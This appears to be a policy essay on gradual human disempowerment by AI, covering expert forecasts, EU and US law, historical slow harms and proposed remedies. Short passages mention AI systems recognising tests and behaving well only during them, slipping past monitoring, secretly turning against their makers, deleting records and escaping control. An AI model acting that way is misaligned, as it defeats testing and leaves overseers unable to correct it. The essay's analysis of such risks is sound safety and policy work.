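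The question closest to gradual reshaping was about the spread of authoritarian government, a slow political change that the panel could judge by an existing democracy index. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two more of the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. But a democracy index might not capture a case where a city's new mayor wins a fair election and then finds that she can't change the budget.

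One of the highest estimates comes from an anonymous researcher in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. The researcher, a computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI company, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 85%. If extinction counts as a form of disempowerment, these estimates imply a 60% chance that people survive but permanently lose control.

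The same researcher considered the evidence weaker and more speculative than governments would normally want before adopting expensive policies. They believed the claims anyway because their judgments had usually proved well calibrated, accomplished people agreed with them, and they thought the counterarguments were poor. Their estimate depended little on what AI can currently do. It rested mainly on the view that descendants always become strange to their ancestors and that AI will speed this up.

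Those reasons may justify taking the possibility seriously, but they can't support a figure as precise as 85%. Other accomplished people disagree with the researcher, and a good record on questions that are settled quickly may not carry over to one about the year 2100. Part of the 85% also depends on whether strange descendants count as a loss, and surveys can't resolve that dispute because it is about values.

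### Hidden failures and visible trends

Type 1 risks can be just as hard to assess before anything goes wrong. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, its developer needs about 300,000 realistic tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A system that can recognise tests and behave well during them might pass them all. Monitoring tools can also miss misbehaviour, as Anthropic found after the break-ins of 2026.

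Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more sharply about misaligned AI and the concentration of power than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime. They attribute the disagreement in both cases to a lack of past cases from which to work out a rate. So a forecaster who doubts estimates of gradual disempowerment for lack of data should be about as doubtful of estimates of the chance that a superintelligent system will secretly turn against its makers.

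A slow trend can still be easy to see if the data has little noise. If the noise in the statistician's index were 0.3 points instead of 3, three readings would be enough to show the trend. Carbon dioxide builds up gradually in the atmosphere from billions of sources, yet scientists can measure its rise from one year to the next. Several measures of delegation are nearly as clear. Anthropic can count how many lines of its code Claude wrote, and a city could count the budget analysts it still employs.

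Climate scientists have also largely solved the problem of having no second Earth for comparison. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both, so measurements at different heights help separate the two causes. This method works because scientists understand the physics well enough to predict the effects of each cause. Nobody has a comparable theory of society that predicts how a loss of influence due to AI would differ from one due to an ageing population or a bad government.

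The two kinds of risk differ most once harm has occurred. When a hidden fault leads an AI to destroy records or break into a hospital's systems, people usually have something to investigate, even if finding the fault takes months. The country whose index has dropped 9 points may have better loans, cheaper laws and satisfied voters, so people there may see no particular reason to investigate.

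## Why is it harder to act on, and what could be done?

Even if the people of that country investigated and concluded that they were losing control, they would find it hard to act. A company whose AI agent has deleted its records can cut off the agent the same evening, and everyone involved wants it to. The country would have to give up loans and laws that people like, in order to prevent a loss that most of them haven't noticed.

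### Gains now, losses later

Suppose a law required people, rather than AI, to decide a tenth of all loan applications, so that enough people keep the skill. It would cost each of four large banks $100 million a year and be worth $20 a year to each of the country's 50 million adults, or $1 billion in total, so the country would gain by passing it. But each bank would have good reason to hire lobbyists to save $100 million, while hardly any citizen would give up an afternoon to defend $20.

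The banks would also pay from the first year, but the country might not need its skilled lenders for twenty years. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds this pattern in most new technologies. Their benefits are concrete and go to particular people right away, but their harms tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". The article also describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on how political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can sustain. Banks could press for similarly optimistic estimates of how much lending AI can safely take over.

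A country that holds back alone also falls behind economically. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 5%, the slower one will be 56% as large as the other after twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people have the least influence.

Courts offer little help against the gradual kind of risk. The company that lost its records can sue whoever sold it the agent, but a citizen who sued over the twenty-year handover would have to identify a defendant, a breach of duty and a loss. Every bank could show that its system lent more soundly than its old staff had, and every supplier could show that its product worked as advertised. Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to calculate damages for one citizen's share of the lost influence.

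Striking would also achieve little for people whose work AI has taken over, whereas a strike by British miners in 1974 helped bring down a government.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view of what happens next: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This happens partly because technologies come to depend on one another. To give up cars, a city would also have to move its shops and rebuild its suburbs.

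With most technologies, late control is difficult but still possible. With Type 2 risk, people may be losing the ability to control things at all. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the chance that a society acts well is the share of the necessary knowledge it has, multiplied by the share of its original control that remains. Over twenty years, knowledge grows steadily from zero to 100%, while control falls by half for an ordinary technology and to zero under Type 2 risk.

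| Year | Knowledge | Control, ordinary technology | Chance of acting well | Control, Type 2 risk | Chance of acting well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 88% | 22% | 75% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 38% | 50% | 25% |
| 15 | 75% | 63% | 47% | 25% | 19% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The chance rises for all twenty years with the ordinary technology, but with Type 2 risk it peaks in year ten and then falls. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows how far control would really fall. In this model, waiting backfires only if control ends up below half its starting level.

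Experience since 1980 contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that rich democracies have managed many technological dangers well. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a known pollutant, so regulators didn't have to wait to learn the effects. Accidents at nuclear power stations were much harder to predict, but there were few stations, skilled organisations ran them, and nearly everyone dreaded a disaster. Regulators could therefore insist on several layers of protection.

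Type 2 risk has neither advantage. Nobody has a reliable account of how delegation reduces people's influence, and the decisions to delegate are spread across thousands of employers and ministries that mostly don't fear the result. The article lists AI among the hardest technologies to manage, because the label covers many different things whose effects depend on how people use them. It also notes that regulators usually catch up late, for example after millions of polluting cars are already on the road. Late regulation works only if the damage can still be reversed.

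### Can anyone steer it?

A change can be enormous without giving people much chance to direct it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to turn out well for people today. It is hard to say what he could have done. Garfinkel says the man lacked leverage. Someone has leverage over a choice if it could go either way, its result will last, and they can foresee whether that result will be good or bad.

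Garfinkel also doubts that many choices last. Some have lasted thousands of years through major religions, but he finds it hard to name others that have lasted even a few hundred. He thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon.

His standard is very demanding because he is concerned with the distant future. British politicians could already see the harm of child labour when they passed the Factory Act of 1833, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and created inspectors to enforce the rules. The law helped children who were alive at the time, and passing it didn't require foreseeing the 21st century. People worried about Type 2 risk could likewise start with harms they can already see, such as a profession that has stopped training beginners.

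But the factories of 1833 still needed workers, whose power to strike grew over the following decades. If a society waited fifty years to regulate human-level AI, its workers might not have that power. Few past choices have lasted, but this is only mildly reassuring because those societies all depended on their people.

Garfinkel is more hopeful about gradual change than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he says gradual change gives people time to do useful work and build institutions before the worst happens. He admits that climate change is a partial counterexample, because governments saw it coming and still haven't done enough, but he thinks they are much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

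### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report "serious incidents". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to certain harms, including death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. But something has to go wrong before the reporting requirement applies, even if a court reads the terms broadly. Hiring software that illegally rejected women would probably qualify, but software that chose fairly and well for twenty years would not.

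The definition of "systemic risk" in the European Union's act is broader. It includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole" and doesn't require an incident. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the act, mentions effects on democratic processes and economic security. It also says the risk grows with a model's reach, which means a model can become more dangerous simply because more people use it.

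This is the provision that fits Type 2 risk best, but it applies only to risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so it might not cover a bank's specialised lending system.

A code of practice from 2025 suggests how developers can comply. It is voluntary, as its drafters explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says its safety chapter concerns the companies that provide such models, not the systems that others build with them. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four dangers:

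- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They also have to look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harms to societal well-being and democratic processes among the possibilities.

In the code, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This definition doesn't cover the Type 2 risk in the invented country, which could shut down any one of its models but couldn't manage if it shut them all down. A developer could still choose to study gradual disempowerment as one of the other risks. It might then correctly conclude that its new model adds little to what older models and its rivals' models already do.

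The act's rules for high-risk uses are less ambitious but may have more effect. They cover hiring and lending, and they require that a human overseer be able to override or stop the system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, and these rules now take effect in December 2027. They protect a person's ability to overrule an individual system, but they don't limit how many decisions a country hands over to AI in total or ensure that the overseer has time to think.

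American state laws are narrower. California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident also has to involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An AI system that cost two million people $1,000 each, one at a time, would do $2 billion in damage without meeting this definition.

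The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so it very probably has the same gap. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage the dangers that the definitions cover, and a slow loss of influence isn't among those dangers.

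### Slow harms that people curbed

Societies have stopped slow harms before. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The cans worked as intended, and no single can did measurable damage. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Every country has since joined, CFC production has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

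*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts ozone depletion among the difficult cases because the way CFCs did harm was new to science. Several things made up for this. Scientists could measure the hole over Antarctica, and the small number of companies that made most of the CFCs could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which put them at a disadvantage, when usually it is the countries holding back from a technology that are disadvantaged.

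Leaded petrol took far longer to phase out. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Newspapers reported the deaths of several workers who made the additive in 1924, but the slow poisoning of the public continued for decades. The United States began cutting lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars, which gave car makers their own reason to want it gone. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by about 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

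Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, yet 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965. By 2022, fewer than 12% did. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societies took decades to act even after people widely understood the harm. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence both governments and culture. The industry used money from cigarette sales to defend its product, and companies that profit from automation could do the same.

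In all three cases, researchers could measure the harm in the air or in people's bodies, and they knew which substance to remove. Substitutes let people keep their refrigerators and cars, but smokers had no equally satisfying one, which helps explain why so many continued. The people who were harmed could still vote, see doctors and hire lawyers.

Type 2 risk has few of these advantages. The main substitute for an AI system that does a job well is a person who does it more slowly, so a country that gave up the system would lose much of the benefit. The risk does resemble the ozone case in that a handful of companies make the most capable models, so they are the obvious place for a treaty to start. The three cases are a biased sample, because nobody can list the slow harms that went unnoticed.

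### Adapting society to AI

Kulveit and colleagues say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The existing measures are partial, and Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful framework for sorting them. Most rules for advanced AI are meant to change which systems developers build or who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to also prepare society for the systems that spread anyway, just as coastal cities build sea walls as well as cutting emissions.

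They divide such preparations into avoidance, which prevents a dangerous use of AI; defence, which prevents that use from causing harm; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. In one of their examples, which is close to Type 2, AI comes to make high-stakes decisions alone and on a large scale, and people can no longer oversee them effectively. They treat this situation as the first harm, even if none of the decisions is bad. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control must address how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

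However, some of the framework's suggestions would miss Type 2 risk. For avoidance, Bernardi and colleagues propose keeping AI out of certain jobs until it has proved trustworthy, as regulators do with new medicines. The invented country's lending system would pass such a trial easily, and its success would encourage the next handover. For remedy, they suggest that agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, but people would first have to recognise the harm. Their suggestions for defence, which include human oversight, audits and protection for whistleblowers, suit Type 2 risk better. They offer all of these as illustrations and don't claim that any would work.

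Resilience here means a society's ability to keep spotting risks, choosing responses and checking the results. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring it by defining the capacities that matter and then choosing indicators for each. Those indicators could show whether a country was able to respond to a warning, but the country would still need to receive one.

### Measuring who decides

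In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggested watching three trends: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. All three are easy to record. If a bank has 20 reviewers for 10,000 applications a day, each application gets less than a minute, which casts doubt on the bank's claim that people make the decisions.

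The override rate is harder to interpret. Suppose a lending system gets 2% of cases wrong and attentive reviewers correct every mistake, so they override it 2% of the time. If the override rate falls to 0.2%, the system may be making a tenth as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be missing nine mistakes in ten. The bank could find out by planting some faulty recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

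Kulveit and colleagues propose national measures of AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. They would also use the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether people can understand them. Laws were long and confusing well before AI, so only a change in the trend would be informative.

As of June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. If auditors compared each new model only with the last one, they would repeat the self-torturer's mistake. They would need a fixed starting point, such as how an institution made decisions in 2026.

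Measurements also help only if somebody responds to them. A regulator could decide the response in advance, for example by requiring a bank to give its reviewers more time whenever they catch fewer than 80% of the planted mistakes. The bank would then find it harder to argue that a lower catch rate was normal.

### Votes and vetoes for people

A government could reserve some decisions for people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. How these minimums are set matters, because people can participate in a decision without controlling it. In the committee described earlier, for example, the six AI members can outvote the five people.

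Suppose the city adds a rule that no decision passes unless at least three people support it. The AI members can no longer decide alone, but if all five people agree on a change, they still need a sixth vote from an AI member. The rule lets people block new decisions but not reverse old ones by themselves, and the new mayor needed to reverse old decisions about the city's budget. A second rule letting any four people pass a measure by themselves would restore that power. If AI still chose which options reached the committee, people would also need the right to add their own.

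Europe has tried a version of this. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with broad exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. A lender could try to get around this by having an employee approve whatever score the computer produces. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself can count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. European lenders still automate a great deal, so the right has probably protected individuals more than it has slowed the delegation of decisions to computers.

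In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country seemed likely to gain much by giving that decision to AI, which probably made the agreement easier. But where AI is valuable, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to evade limits that cost them more, so they think such limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps".

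Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also strengthen the influence people already have. They suggest faster and more representative forms of democracy, and AI delegates that bargain faithfully on people's behalf. Ireland tried a more representative form on a small scale before its 2018 referendum on abortion, when an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens studied the question and made recommendations. But Kulveit and colleagues aren't sure that more direct democracy would help in the long run. If AI had come to shape what people want, a government that followed public opinion more closely would be easier to lead astray.

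### Practising without AI

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct later, keeping several options open, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For AI, that means keeping people who can still do the work. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

Keeping staff in practice can pay for itself. The hospitals in the earlier example saved $2 million a year by letting AI order their medicines, but their expected loss from failures was $2.5 million a year, which left them $500,000 worse off. Keeping their pharmacists in practice would reduce that expected loss to $300,000 a year. If the practice costs $500,000 a year, the hospitals would come out $1.2 million ahead each year.

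Those figures cover only protection against a failure. The hospitals might also want to take the work back from a system that was working well, because patients or staff had come to dislike the arrangement. The accounts leave out the value of being able to do this, so hospitals would probably pay for less practice than a society worried about Type 2 risk would want.

One encouraging precedent comes from the US Naval Academy, which stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could disable the satellites. The academy for merchant officers had never stopped teaching it, so the knowledge was still in regular use.

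Cities could arrange this deliberately. For example, one city in a group of ten could keep six budget analysts at a total cost of $900,000 a year. If all ten split the bill equally, each would pay $90,000 for people who could rebuild its budget. The arrangement would fail if each city left the others to pay, or if all ten needed the analysts at once.

Individuals can also practise thinking independently. Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he expects he would otherwise accept whatever it gives him. He told RAND that he hasn't perfected the habit.

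### Taxes and ownership

Taxes could restore some of the spending power that people lose with their wages. In the earlier example, the economy grew to $1 trillion but households received only $120 billion of it, or 12%. A 30% tax on the other $880 billion, paid out to households, would raise their share to about 38%. Returning to the original 60% would require a tax of about 55%, even if companies didn't respond by investing less or moving abroad.

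Countries can limit such moves by acting together. More than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies in 2021. The United States has since negotiated exemptions for its own firms, so even a fairly low common rate has been hard to maintain.

Such payments would also leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors, which would give some people an income while ensuring that those sectors still need them.

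Giving people shares instead of payments could reduce their dependence on the state, but the people who receive shares don't always keep them. In 1992, Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the economy. Norway avoids this by holding its shares in a public fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Citizens can't sell their part, but they have to trust the government to manage it. Both countries were sharing out wealth that already existed, and nobody has tried either method with income from AI on a scale that could replace wages.

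### Slowing down

Developers could also agree to slow the development of AI. In the model of knowledge and control, suppose a country stops delegating in year ten and studies the effects for five years. Its knowledge rises to 75% and its control stays at 50%, so its chance of acting well in year fifteen is 38%, compared with 19% without the pause. The rise to 38% depends on people continuing to learn during the pause. If they can learn about the effects only by watching delegation spread, the chance stays at 25%.

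Pausing development is less direct than pausing delegation, because banks could go on replacing staff with the models they already had. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would mainly delay when AI could take over the remaining work, along with any medicines and other discoveries that better models might produce.

Scientists have kept such agreements before. In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the control of research like this largely to public funding and small, closely connected groups of researchers, but AI developers depend mostly on private money and compete for customers. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted days to weeks and dealt with security.

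Bernardi and colleagues recommend a milder measure, in which developers release each new system to a few users first to give society more time to adapt. A government could also limit delegation, for example by letting each public body hand over only one major function every two years. But that rule would not have protected the city that lost control of its budget, because its five delegations were three years apart.
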